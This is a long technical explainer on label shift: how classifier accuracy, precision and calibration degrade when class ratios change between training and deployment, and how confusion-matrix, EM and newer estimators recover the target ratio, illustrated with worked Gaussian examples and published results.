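# How classifiers fail when class ratios differ between source and target domains, and what restores their accuracy

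## Class ratios, subpopulations and why a fixed classifier loses accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns each example it receives, such as a chest X-ray, to one of a set of classes. Developers train it on examples whose correct classes, or labels, they know, then use it on examples without labels. The population that supplied the training data is the source domain, and the population where people use the classifier is the target domain. The usual accuracy guarantees assume that the two are the same. A source-only classifier is one used in the target domain without any adaptation, and its accuracy there can be well below what its developers measured.

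One of the simplest ways two domains can differ is in class ratio, written p(y), which is the proportions in which the classes occur. Disease prevalence is a common example. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a pneumonia predictor in August, on patients of whom 0.1% have pneumonia. For months the predictor flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The predictor hasn't changed, so the patients must have. The true rate is probably above 5%, because a model fitted when pneumonia was rare will underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

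Researchers often create the mismatch in class ratios themselves when they collect training data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker's *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* gives the example of a case-control study in which the investigators chose the subjects so that half have a disease. A model trained on such data starts from a prevalence of 50%, which almost no clinic has. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 3* (2024) gives another example from image recognition, where training sets often contain equal numbers of each class even though the classes aren't equally common in the world.

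### Kinds of shift

Under label shift, the class ratio p(y) changes but p(x|y), the distribution of inputs x within each class y, stays the same. For example, more people have pneumonia in January than in August, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same in both months. Label shift has several other names. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) lists "prior probability shift" and "class-prior change", and *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses "prevalence shift".

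Under covariate shift, by contrast, the mix of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, stays the same. Label shift usually changes p(x) too, so a change in the inputs alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, or the features produce the class. Label shift fits the first case and covariate shift the second. The two assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions from the same data. Suppose the only feature is a cough, and coughs become more common. Under covariate shift, the probability of pneumonia given a cough stays the same, but under label shift it may rise substantially during an epidemic, as Lipton and colleagues note.

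Real data seldom satisfy either assumption exactly. In relaxed label shift, the class ratio can change freely and the appearance of each class changes somewhat too. This would happen if the January patients also came from a hospital with a different X-ray machine.

The term "subpopulation shift" causes the most confusion because authors use it for two different things. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition broad enough to cover both. The source data are a mixture of groups, each with its own distribution P_g and share α_g, and the target data are a mixture of the same groups with different shares β_g. Yang and colleagues warn that different choices of what counts as a group lead to "vastly different problem settings".

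If the groups are the classes themselves, subpopulation shift is a change in class ratio. Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift*, use the term this way. Their example is an online shop that opens in new regions, where the balance between sports goods and kitchen goods differs from the balance at home. (Their shop also acquires a new category, weapons, which is a separate problem.)

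If the groups are subtypes within a class, their proportions can change while the class ratio may stay the same, which can be called within-class shift. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) gives the example of a program that tells dogs from cats, trained mostly on Labradors and beagles and then tested mostly on Chihuahuas and pit bulls. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) also uses "subpopulation shift" in this sense, as when a "vehicle" class goes from half motorcycles to nearly all motorcycles.

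The distinction matters because a pure change in class ratio does not change the classifier's error rate on each class, whereas within-class shift does. For example, a hypothetical pneumonia classifier that catches 95% of bacterial cases and 60% of viral ones catches 88% of all pneumonia cases when 80% are bacterial, but 67% when 80% are viral. The share of patients with pneumonia is the same in both situations, so knowing the class ratio would not help. An experiment on one kind of subpopulation shift is therefore weak evidence about the other, and the derivation that follows holds only for label shift.

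### Old error rates, new weights

Take two classes, positive and negative. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the classifier calls positive, and the true negative rate is the share of negatives that it calls negative. Accuracy is their average, weighted by how common each class is:

accuracy = p(positive) × true positive rate + p(negative) × true negative rate

Under label shift both rates stay put. Lipton and colleagues prove this in two lines: the classifier's output depends only on x, the distribution of x within each class is the same in both domains, and so the distribution of outputs within each class is the same too. Only the weights move. Subtracting the source accuracy from the target accuracy gives

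change in accuracy = change in p(positive) × (true positive rate − true negative rate)

A fixed classifier loses accuracy when the class it handles worse becomes more common, and gains accuracy when that class becomes rarer. If it handles both classes equally well, its accuracy stays the same. Ordinary training on unbalanced data tends to produce a classifier that handles one class worse. When positives outnumber negatives two to one, a classifier gets the most answers right by favouring "positive" in doubtful cases, which raises its true positive rate but lowers its true negative rate. If the ratio then reverses, accuracy falls because it depends mostly on the lower rate.

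### The best threshold moves as well

There is a separate effect, which concerns the decision that would be best in the target domain rather than the score of the old one. Many classifiers output a probability for each class, and the user (or the software) picks the class with the highest. Bayes' rule ties that probability to the class ratio. In the source domain,

p(x|y) = p_S(y|x) × p_S(x) / p_S(y)

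and in the target domain the same equation holds with T in place of S. Label shift makes the left-hand sides equal. Saerens and colleagues set the right-hand sides equal and solve for the target probability:

p_T(y|x) = [p_S(x) / p_T(x)] × [p_T(y) / p_S(y)] × p_S(y|x)

The first bracket is the same for every class, so it drops out once the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. With w(y) = p_T(y) / p_S(y), what remains is

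p_T(y|x) = w(y) × p_S(y|x) / Σ_k w(k) × p_S(k|x)

The simplest form of reweighting multiplies each class's source probability by w, the ratio of that class's new proportion to its old one, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. For two classes, odds (the probability of positive divided by the probability of negative) are easier to use, because the correction is then a single multiplication by w(positive) / w(negative).

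The formula predates its use by Saerens and colleagues, who call it well known. Elkan (2001) had already proved the two-class version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and remarked that it relaxes a basic assumption of nearly all machine learning research, that training and test data come from the same population.

The classifier that makes the fewest errors in the target domain labels an example positive when its *target* probability exceeds one half. *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem* (Maity, Sun and Banerjee, 2020) measures every other classifier against this rule. A source-only classifier instead applies the one-half threshold to the *source* probability, which puts its decision boundary in a different place. The correction requires w, which depends on the target class ratio. We take that ratio as given here, but many works address how to estimate it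 from unlabelled data, including *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026).

### A worked example

Suppose x is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1 and with mean +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The ratio of positives to negatives is 2:1 in the source domain and 1:2 in the target domain. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also illustrates label shift with one normal curve per class.

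At any point x, the positive density is e^(2x) times the negative density. In the source domain the odds of a positive are therefore 2 × e^(2x), which equals 1 at x = −(ln 2)/2, or about −0.35. The best source classifier calls everything above −0.35 positive. Of the positives, 0.911 lie above that cut; of the negatives, 0.743 lie below it. So

source accuracy = 2/3 × 0.911 + 1/3 × 0.743 = 0.855

target accuracy = 1/3 × 0.911 + 2/3 × 0.743 = 0.799

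The classifier has lost 5.6 percentage points, though neither the classifier nor the look of either class has changed.

In the target domain the odds of a positive are ½ × e^(2x), which equals 1 at x = +0.35, so the cut should move there. The true positive rate is then 0.743 and the true negative rate 0.911, and accuracy is 1/3 × 0.743 + 2/3 × 0.911 = 0.855 again. Someone who has only the source model's probabilities can make the same correction by raising the threshold on them from 0.5 to 0.8, because at x = +0.35 the source odds are 2 × 2 = 4, a probability of 0.8. Elkan shows that a threshold of 0.8 is also equivalent to multiplying the number of negatives in the training set by 0.8/0.2 = 4. That changes the source ratio of one negative to two positives into four to two, the target ratio.

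Moving the cut changes predictions only in the strip between −0.35 and +0.35. About 16.8% of target examples fall in it, and two thirds of those are negatives. The old cut misclassifies all of these negatives and the new cut classifies them correctly, which adds 11.2 points of accuracy. But the new cut misclassifies the positives in the strip, which loses 5.6 points.

Because this example is symmetric, a domain with a ratio of 1:2 is exactly as hard as one with 2:1, so moving the cut recovers all the lost accuracy. In general, a change in ratio can also make the domain harder, and moving the cut can't recover that part of the loss. With the same two curves, but nine positives for every negative in the source and equal numbers in the target, the source-optimal cut is at −1.10, and its accuracy falls from 93.0% on the source to 72.1% on the target. The best cut for the target, at zero, raises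 accuracy only to 84.1%. The other nine points or so are lost because a balanced population is harder to classify than one where always guessing "positive" is right 90% of the time.

A threshold can also be misplaced without any fall in accuracy. A classifier trained on balanced data from these curves puts its threshold at zero and gets 84.1% of each class right, so it scores 84.1% at any class ratio. In the 2:1 target, the best threshold would score 1.4 points higher, but comparing source accuracy with target accuracy would not reveal this. Saerens and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained small neural networks on an artificial two-class data set with 500 examples of each class, then tested them at class ratios from 10:90 to 90:10. Without any correction, average accuracy was 87.0% on the balanced test sets and 90.1% on those with 10% positives. Correcting the outputs with the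 true ratio raised the 90.1% to 94.0%.

### What label shift damages, and which metric shows it

The table gives several common measures for the first version of the example (source 2:1, target 1:2). Precision is the share of examples classified as positive that are positive. Balanced accuracy, also called average per-class accuracy, is the unweighted mean of the true positive and true negative rates. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so it measures ranking quality and involves no threshold.

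| Measure | Source, cut at −0.35 | Target, cut at −0.35 | Target, cut at +0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 91.1% | 91.1% | 74.3% |
| True negative rate | 74.3% | 74.3% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy | 85.5% | 79.9% | 85.5% |
| Precision | 87.6% | 64.0% | 80.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Label shift doesn't change the per-class rates or any metric computed from them without the class ratio. It also doesn't change how well the classifier ranks examples, as measured by AUC, because AUC compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each. The correction preserves the ranking too, because it multiplies all the odds by the same number.

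Accuracy falls, and precision falls much further, from 87.6% to 64.0%, because there are now half as many positives and twice as many negatives that could trigger false alarms. Moving the decision threshold mostly restores precision, but the classifier then finds fewer of the positives. Whether that trade is worthwhile in a clinic depends on how harmful a missed case is.

A change in class ratios also spoils calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the examples to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are positive, and likewise for every other probability. The source model in the example is perfectly calibrated in the source domain. In the target domain the correct odds are a quarter of the model's, so only 20% of the examples that it rates at 50% are positive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*,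 show the same failure with two Gaussian classes in the plane, balanced in the source and 20:80 in the target. They used the best possible source model, so poor training doesn't explain the failure. The target points that it scored between 40% and 60% were far from evenly split between the classes. By the formula above, between 73% and 86% of the points at any such score belong to the class that has grown.

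Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured these harms separately on 30 medical image tasks. They tested their networks on balanced data and then on subsets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and thresholds tuned on the balanced data were no longer suitable. Recalibrating with the new class ratio cut the expected cost of the decisions by 25% on average, compared with no recalibration. Without recalibration, scores on the development data were also a poor guide to performance on the shifted data, with accuracy differing by as much as 0.18 and the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, by as much as 0.46. Of 53 papers that had used the same data sets, only one mentioned recalibration.

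Measures that don't depend on the class ratio are not enough on their own. In the table, balanced accuracy is 82.7% and AUC is 0.921 in all three columns, although the classifier in the middle column makes 5.6 more mistakes per hundred examples than the one on the right. These two measures don't show whether the threshold is in the right place, which is the main thing to check in a method meant to handle a changed class ratio.

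Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, press this objection against AUC, which in their account measures how an ideally calibrated version of the model would perform, and not the model that the hospital has. They illustrate it with predictions of death in intensive care. AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, yet the scores were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and hardly miscalibrated at all for Caucasian patients. Plain accuracy misled in a different way. Flores and colleagues attribute the observed accuracy gap between the groups entirely to a difference in death rates; at equal death rates, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. (The sample is too small to support conclusions about the full data set, as they acknowledge.)

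Accuracy is still the natural measure if all mistakes are equally serious, as long as it is computed at the target domain's class ratio. That doesn't always require target labels. Godau and colleagues take the per-class error rates from the development data and weight them by the class proportions expected in the new setting, which amounts to using the accuracy formula as a forecast. In the worked example, it would have predicted the 79.9%. Their forecasts stayed reliable across the whole range of imbalance, even with slightly wrong proportions. However, the test subsets came from the same data sets as the training images, so the appearance of each class did not change.

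### Why well-separated classes hardly suffer

If the two curves are further apart, with means of +3 and −3, the source-optimal cut is at −0.12, and the same reversal from 2:1 to 1:2 lowers accuracy only from 99.87% to 99.84%. Both effects nearly vanish. The change in accuracy is proportional to the gap between the true positive and true negative rates, which is tiny when both are close to 1. The best cut still moves, but only to +0.12, and almost no examples lie between the two cuts.

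When the classes don't overlap at all, every x belongs to one class for certain, so p(y|x) is 0 or 1 everywhere and reweighting by w can't change it. Label shift and covariate shift become the same thing, and the old classifier remains the best one. Podkopaev and Ramdas make a similar point about prediction sets, which are lists of candidate classes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability. On almost perfectly separable data, they expect these sets to keep containing the true class at about the stated rate, however the class proportions change.

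Precision can change with the class ratio even when accuracy doesn't. A test that correctly classifies 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people has 99% accuracy at any prevalence, but its precision falls from 99% when half the people are sick to 9% when one in a thousand is.

Saerens and colleagues also tested real medical data, training networks on 50 cases of each class and applying them to test sets with a class ratio of 20:80. Correcting with the true ratio raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% on a diabetes data set and from 68.0% to 79.1% on a liver data set. On a breast cancer data set, where accuracy was already 91.3% without correction, it rose only to 92.6%. An estimated ratio could not be expected to do much better than the true one, so any two remedies of this type had room to differ by only about 1.3 points on the breast cancer data.

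## From 2002: estimating the new class ratio and reweighting the classifier

Reweighting requires w(y), each class's target proportion divided by its source proportion. The source proportion can be computed from the labelled data. The target data have no labels, and counting the classifier's predictions there gives the wrong proportion. In the two-Gaussian example, a third of the target examples are positive. The source classifier labels 91.1% of the positives as positive, but also 25.7% of the negatives, so it labels 1/3 × 0.911 + 2/3 × 0.257 = 47.5% of the target data positive. Correcting with that figure would move the cut from −0.35 to only +0.05, instead of the correct +0.35.

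### Inverting the confusion matrix

The error in the count is predictable, which makes it reversible. Under label shift the two rates, 91.1% and 25.7%, are the same in both domains, so anyone can measure them on source examples that the classifier didn't train on. If π is the unknown share of positives in the target domain, then

0.475 = π × 0.911 + (1 − π) × 0.257

and therefore

π = (0.475 − 0.257) / (0.911 − 0.257) = 0.333

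which is the true share.

With k classes the same reasoning gives k equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the proportion of source examples that belong to class j and receive prediction i. Let μ_i be the proportion of target examples that receive prediction i. When class j becomes w_j times as common, every entry in column j grows by the factor w_j, and the rows of the rescaled matrix must add up to the predictions seen in the target data:

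C w = μ, so w = C⁻¹ μ

In the example the two equations are

0.607 × w(positive) + 0.086 × w(negative) = 0.475

0.059 × w(positive) + 0.248 × w(negative) = 0.525

and the solution is w(positive) = 0.5 and w(negative) = 2. Positives have become half as common and negatives twice as common.

Buck and Gart used this method in epidemiology in 1966 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and by 2002 Saerens and colleagues described it as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues learned of the epidemiological version only after submitting their own, which they named Black Box Shift Estimation. They added guarantees and a demonstration on images. "Black box" means that the method uses only the classifier's outputs. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, because the confusion matrix records its mistakes.

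The method rests on three conditions. Label shift must hold, every class in the target domain must also occur in the source domain, and C must be invertible, which fails if the classifier's predictions don't distinguish between some of the classes. Given these, the estimate converges to the true w as the data grow. Lipton and colleagues also bound the error for finite samples. With n held-out source examples, m target examples and a constant c, with high probability

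‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here ŵ is the estimate and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which falls to zero as the classifier loses the ability to tell some classes apart. The term ‖w‖² grows with the size of the shift. Lipton and colleagues recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when you can choose which examples to label but don't know the target ratio, to guard against a very large w later.

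### Expectation-maximisation

A confusion matrix records only the predicted labels, so an example that the classifier rates 51% positive counts the same as one rated 99% positive. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating a quantity when some of the data, here the labels, is missing.

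The method exploits a circularity. Given the target class ratio, the reweighting formula produces the right probability for each target example. Given the right probabilities, their average is the target class ratio. EM starts from a guess and alternates:

1. Set the first guess of the target ratio, q⁰(y), to the source ratio p_S(y).
2. For every target example x_k, correct the classifier's output with the current guess: q^s(y|x_k) = [q^s(y) / p_S(y)] × p_S(y|x_k), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.
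3. Average these corrected probabilities over the N target examples to get the next guess: q^(s+1)(y) = (1/N) × Σ_k q^s(y|x_k).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The last round gives both the estimated class ratio and the corrected predictions, and the classifier does not need retraining. In the two-Gaussian example, with plentiful target data, the estimated share of positives starts at 66.7% and falls to 48.8%, 40.3%, 36.5% and 34.8%. It approaches the true share of 33.3%, with the error roughly halving each round.

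The procedure works because each round increases the likelihood of the target data, or at least never lowers it. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed examples under a given class ratio. Written directly, it involves p(x|y), which is very hard to estimate for images. Bayes' rule replaces p(x|y) by quantities the classifier supplies, and the logarithm of the likelihood becomes

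constant + Σ_k log Σ_y [q(y) / p_S(y)] × p_S(y|x_k)

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, a ratio better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) showed that any local maximum is also the best overall, because the log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of q and is therefore concave.

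Saerens and colleagues published the first version of the method in 2001 for use in remote sensing. When a program labels parts of satellite images as forest, farmland or city, the class ratio changes from image to image. The table compares both estimators with the true ratio for the three medical data sets in the 2002 study, where the true share of the smaller class was 20%.

| Data set | Share estimated by EM | Share estimated by confusion matrix | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy with EM | Accuracy with confusion matrix | Accuracy with true ratio |
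| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |

EM gave the better estimate on two of the three data sets, but the accuracies barely differed except on diabetes. A slightly wrong decision threshold reduces accuracy only a little, because few examples lie near it. On the diabetes and liver data, both methods recovered well over half of the accuracy that the true ratio would have restored.

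On the artificial data set from the same study, the confusion-matrix method was also more sensitive than EM to a poorly trained classifier. Across 16 combinations of training and test sizes, it overestimated a true share of 20% by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for EM.

Correcting for a change in class ratio when there has been none slightly reduces accuracy. On the artificial data at an unchanged 50:50, EM lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore suggest first using a likelihood-ratio test to compare how well the estimated and source ratios fit the target data, and correcting only if the improvement is too large to be chance. The test detected the change in all ten runs at every shifted ratio and raised no false alarms at 50:50. Lipton and colleagues instead test whether the distribution of the classifier's predictions differs between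 the two domains. Under label shift and with an invertible confusion matrix, this distribution changes if and only if the class ratio does.

### Making label shift on purpose

Most later evidence comes from two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). Researchers create the shift by choosing a class ratio and drawing images of each class to match it. Lipton and colleagues set out three designs that others have reused. Knock-out shift deletes a fraction of one class. Tweak-one shift gives one class a chosen share, such as 90%, and divides the rest equally. Dirichlet shift draws the whole class ratio at random, with a parameter α that controls how uneven it is. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* lists one draw at α = 0.1 in which a single class has 44% of the examples and three classes have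 practically none. In a draw at α = 10, every class has between 6% and 13%.

Every image of a class comes from the same pool, so p(x|y) stays fixed by construction. These experiments therefore measure how well an estimator works when its main assumption is true, but not how often that assumption is true in practice.

In the first such experiments, Lipton and colleagues compared their confusion-matrix estimator with kernel mean matching, an earlier method that reweights the classes to match the raw inputs between domains rather than the predictions. Kernel mean matching has to invert a matrix with a row for every example, so it could handle at most 8,000 MNIST images. The confusion-matrix estimator had no such limit, and its error shrank faster as the data grew. Lipton and colleagues also found that retraining classifiers with the estimated weights improved accuracy on both collections when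 the shift was large.

### Regularised estimation for small samples

If the estimated matrix C is close to singular, inverting it turns small sampling errors in its entries into large errors in w. The guarantee of Lipton and colleagues also does not apply below a certain sample size. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) addresses these problems in two steps.

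They first estimate how far w is from "no change". Write θ = w − 1, so that θ is zero for every class when the ratio hasn't moved, and let b be the difference between the target and source proportions of each prediction. The exact equation would be Cθ = b. Instead of solving it, they choose the θ that minimises

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ × ‖θ‖

The second term penalises large shifts, so the estimate moves away from "no change" only as far as the data justify. The constant Δ reflects the uncertainty in C. Their error bound needs no minimum sample size, and they calculate that it improves on the earlier bound by a factor of about k, the number of classes.

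The second step scales the estimate θ by a factor λ, so the training weights become 1 + λθ. Setting λ = 0 ignores the estimate, and λ = 1 applies it in full. On MNIST, with 1,000 source examples in which five digits were very rare and a target with equal numbers of all ten, the best λ depended on how many target images were available. With a handful, the unweighted classifier was the most accurate. Between 10 and 500, an intermediate λ was best, and above 1,000, full weighting was best. When the initial classifier was worse, more target images were needed before weighting improved accuracy.

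Azizzadenesheli and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy by at least 10% over both the fully weighted and the unweighted classifier when target samples were few, and by up to 20% over earlier methods when samples were plentiful and shifts were large. They also caution that comparing two estimators with each other isn't enough, because in some of their settings the unweighted classifier beat both their method and the plain confusion-matrix method. This caution applies to much of the literature.

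### Calibration

Unlike the confusion-matrix method, EM assumes the classifier's probabilities are accurate, but modern neural networks are usually overconfident. For the two Gaussian curves with a balanced source and a cut at zero, suppose the classifier reports only which side of the cut an example is on, and always claims to be 95% sure when it is right 84.1% of the time. The maximum-likelihood estimate then moves only 76% of the way from 50% to the true share of positives. If the true share is 10%, the estimate is 19.7%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that for this kind of classifier, the error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift.

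The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. The developer picks the T that best fits held-out source data. Alexandari and colleagues found that this is not enough for label shift. A single T can make a network less confident overall, but it can't fix a tendency to predict one class too often. Their alternative, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adds one constant per class to the scores. A related method, vector scaling, also gives each class its own multiplier.

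The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 held-out source images and 8,000 target images. Each number is the median squared error in the estimated w, in thousandths, so lower is better.

| Estimator and calibration | α = 0.1 (severe shift) | α = 1 | α = 10 (mild shift) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EM, none | 7.95 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 6.93 | 1.48 | 0.58 |
| EM, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
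| Confusion matrix with probabilities, none | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Regularised confusion matrix with probabilities, none | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The last two rows use a "soft" confusion matrix, which adds up predicted probabilities instead of counting hard decisions. Under severe shift, uncalibrated EM is nearly nine times worse than the confusion matrix, while properly calibrated EM is about four times better. Under mild shift, the choice hardly matters. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regularised method beat EM in some mild-shift settings even after calibration.

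Alexandari and colleagues also tested their approach on grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (healthy) to 4. In the source data, 73% of the images were healthy, and the researchers resampled the target data so that 50% or 90% were. With 1,500 images for calibration, EM with bias-corrected scaling raised accuracy by 4.6 points at 50% healthy and by 3.7 points at 90%. EM without calibration raised it by 2.2 and 1.6 points. These tests complement those of Godau and colleagues, who took the new prevalence as an input rather than estimating it from the images.

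EM can also fail badly, as it did on the retinopathy data. It needs the source ratio p_S(y), and the obvious estimate is the class frequencies in the source labels. When Alexandari and colleagues used this estimate after ordinary temperature scaling, accuracy fell by 65 points in one setting and 92 in the other. The cause is a mismatch between a class's share of the labels and its average predicted probability. This mismatch makes EM find a shift even when source and target are identical, and each round amplifies it. Setting p_S(y) to the average prediction on held-out source data instead raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. With bias-corrected scaling, the two choices gave the same results because the added constants make the average predictions match the class frequencies.

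### One account of both methods

By 2020 the two families looked like rivals, one with guarantees and the other with better results. Garg and colleagues showed that they are versions of one procedure. First choose a summary z of each input. Then find the weights that make the source distribution of z, reweighted by class, match the target distribution:

p_T(z) = Σ_y p_S(z, y) × w(y), for every value of z

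If z is the predicted class, these equations are Cw = μ. If z is the classifier's full list of probabilities, it has too many possible values to solve the equations one by one, so maximum likelihood finds the closest match. The solution is unique if the distributions p(z|y) are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution of z is a weighted combination of the others'. For a calibrated classifier, this is equivalent to the soft confusion matrix being invertible, so EM needs no more separation between the classes than the older method.

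This account also explains why calibration matters so much for EM. When the probabilities are calibrated, maximum likelihood matches the distribution of z and converges to the true w. The confusion matrix achieves calibration more crudely, by replacing every prediction of "cat" with the actual mix of classes among source images that received that prediction. The resulting probabilities are correct, but they are the same for every such image.

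Garg and colleagues then tested whether EM did better because it maximises likelihood or because it uses more detailed probabilities. Maximum likelihood on the coarse probabilities from the confusion matrix performed about as well as inverting the matrix, and clearly worse than maximum likelihood on the full probabilities. In a second test, on two Gaussians whose exact probabilities they knew, they grouped the probabilities into bins, and the error fell as the number of bins grew. EM's advantage therefore comes from the detail in the probabilities. Using the full probabilities reduced the squared error by a factor of 2 to 10, depending on the size of the shift.

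Their error bound has two parts. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of target examples, but more target data does not reduce the error from the classifier's miscalibration in the source domain. For example, a hospital with a badly calibrated model can collect scans for years and still get the wrong prevalence.

### Retraining or adjusting the predictions

One can use an estimate of w to adjust the trained classifier's predictions, as EM does in its second step, or to retrain the classifier with each example's loss multiplied by w(y). Under label shift, the average weighted loss on source data equals the average unweighted loss on target data, so minimizing the first also minimizes the second. In the running example, each positive counts half and each negative counts double, which changes the ratio from 2:1 to 1:2.

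With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, weighting the training data and adjusting the predictions lead to the same classifier. When the model is too simple to fit everything, weighting makes it fit best where the target data are, which no later adjustment can do. But weighting requires a new training run for every target domain, whereas a hospital group that adjusts predictions can use one model in all its clinics. Adjustment, however, requires calibrated probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues note that applying even a good estimate of w to uncalibrated outputs sometimes lowers accuracy.

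Lipton and colleagues and Azizzadenesheli and colleagues both retrained the classifier on weighted examples. But in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton reported that the weights influence a deep network early in training and that this influence fades in later epochs (passes through the training data). A large network can eventually fit every training example almost perfectly, and once all the losses are near zero, doubling or halving some of them changes very little. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had foreseen that the weights may not alter the result at all if the network fits the source data exactly and training picks the simplest such fit.

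The finding changed practice. Alexandari and colleagues cite it as a reason not to retrain, and Garg and colleagues describe retraining as potentially problematic for very large networks. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* goes further and calls weighting "proven ineffective" for deep networks. That is too strong, because the effect of weighting fades with training and is still present if training stops early. The earlier successes are therefore consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding. On CIFAR-10, for instance, Lipton and colleagues trained a small network for only ten epochs.

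*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* concludes that current methods for adjusting predictions are not consistently effective. It reports that at α = 0.1, adjustment slightly raised accuracy but significantly lowered macro-averaged recall, also called balanced accuracy. At larger α, adjustment made no significant difference to accuracy.

The fall in recall, at least, is expected in theory. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have roughly equal numbers of each class, and the best classifier for equal classes also has the highest macro-averaged recall. Label shift leaves each class's error rate unchanged, so any adjustment that favours the common classes must lower macro-averaged recall. Adjusting a classifier trained on balanced data is therefore a mistake if every class matters equally. The small gains in accuracy are less surprising for a network that already separates the classes well.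 With calibrated EM on CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues found larger gains of about 5.8 points at α = 0.1, 2.1 at α = 1 and 0.8 at α = 10.

### Estimators of 2025 and 2026

Recent estimators still start from a trained classifier's probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* introduces LEIP, which relies on a good classifier's most confident predictions being nearly always right. LEIP accepts those predictions and counts the classes among them. Then, going through the remaining examples from most to least confident, it corrects each one's probabilities using the current counts, assigns the most probable class and updates the counts. A final pass corrects all the examples using the final counts. Each update depends only on which class is most probable, so LEIP can tolerate some errors in the probabilities that would mislead EM.

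On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, with 2,500 held-out images and bias-corrected scaling, the mean squared error in w, in thousandths, was 2.07 for LEIP, 3.16 for EM and 4.66 for the regularised confusion matrix. Counting an uncalibrated network's predictions gave an error of 50.1. With vector scaling, LEIP and EM were closer, at 0.78 and 0.89. Without calibration, the regularised confusion matrix had the lowest error of the three (5.27, against 12.62 for LEIP and 14.06 for EM). This agrees with the earlier finding of Alexandari and colleagues, and the choice of calibration again made more difference than the choice between EM and LEIP.

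Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, tackle data with many classes, some of them rare. With 1,000 classes and a modest target sample, EM has only a few examples from which to estimate each proportion. They add a prior belief about the target ratio, in the form of a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter α_j per class. This changes only the averaging step of EM. The new proportion of class j becomes proportional to

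(α_j − 1) + Σ_k q(j|x_k)

as if the sample contained α_j − 1 extra examples of the class. When every α_j is 1, the method is ordinary EM. An earlier Bayesian method used the same α for all classes, while Hu and Barria estimate a separate value for each, along with the ratio itself. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, they report an error up to 40% lower than the best previous methods. They measured it by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

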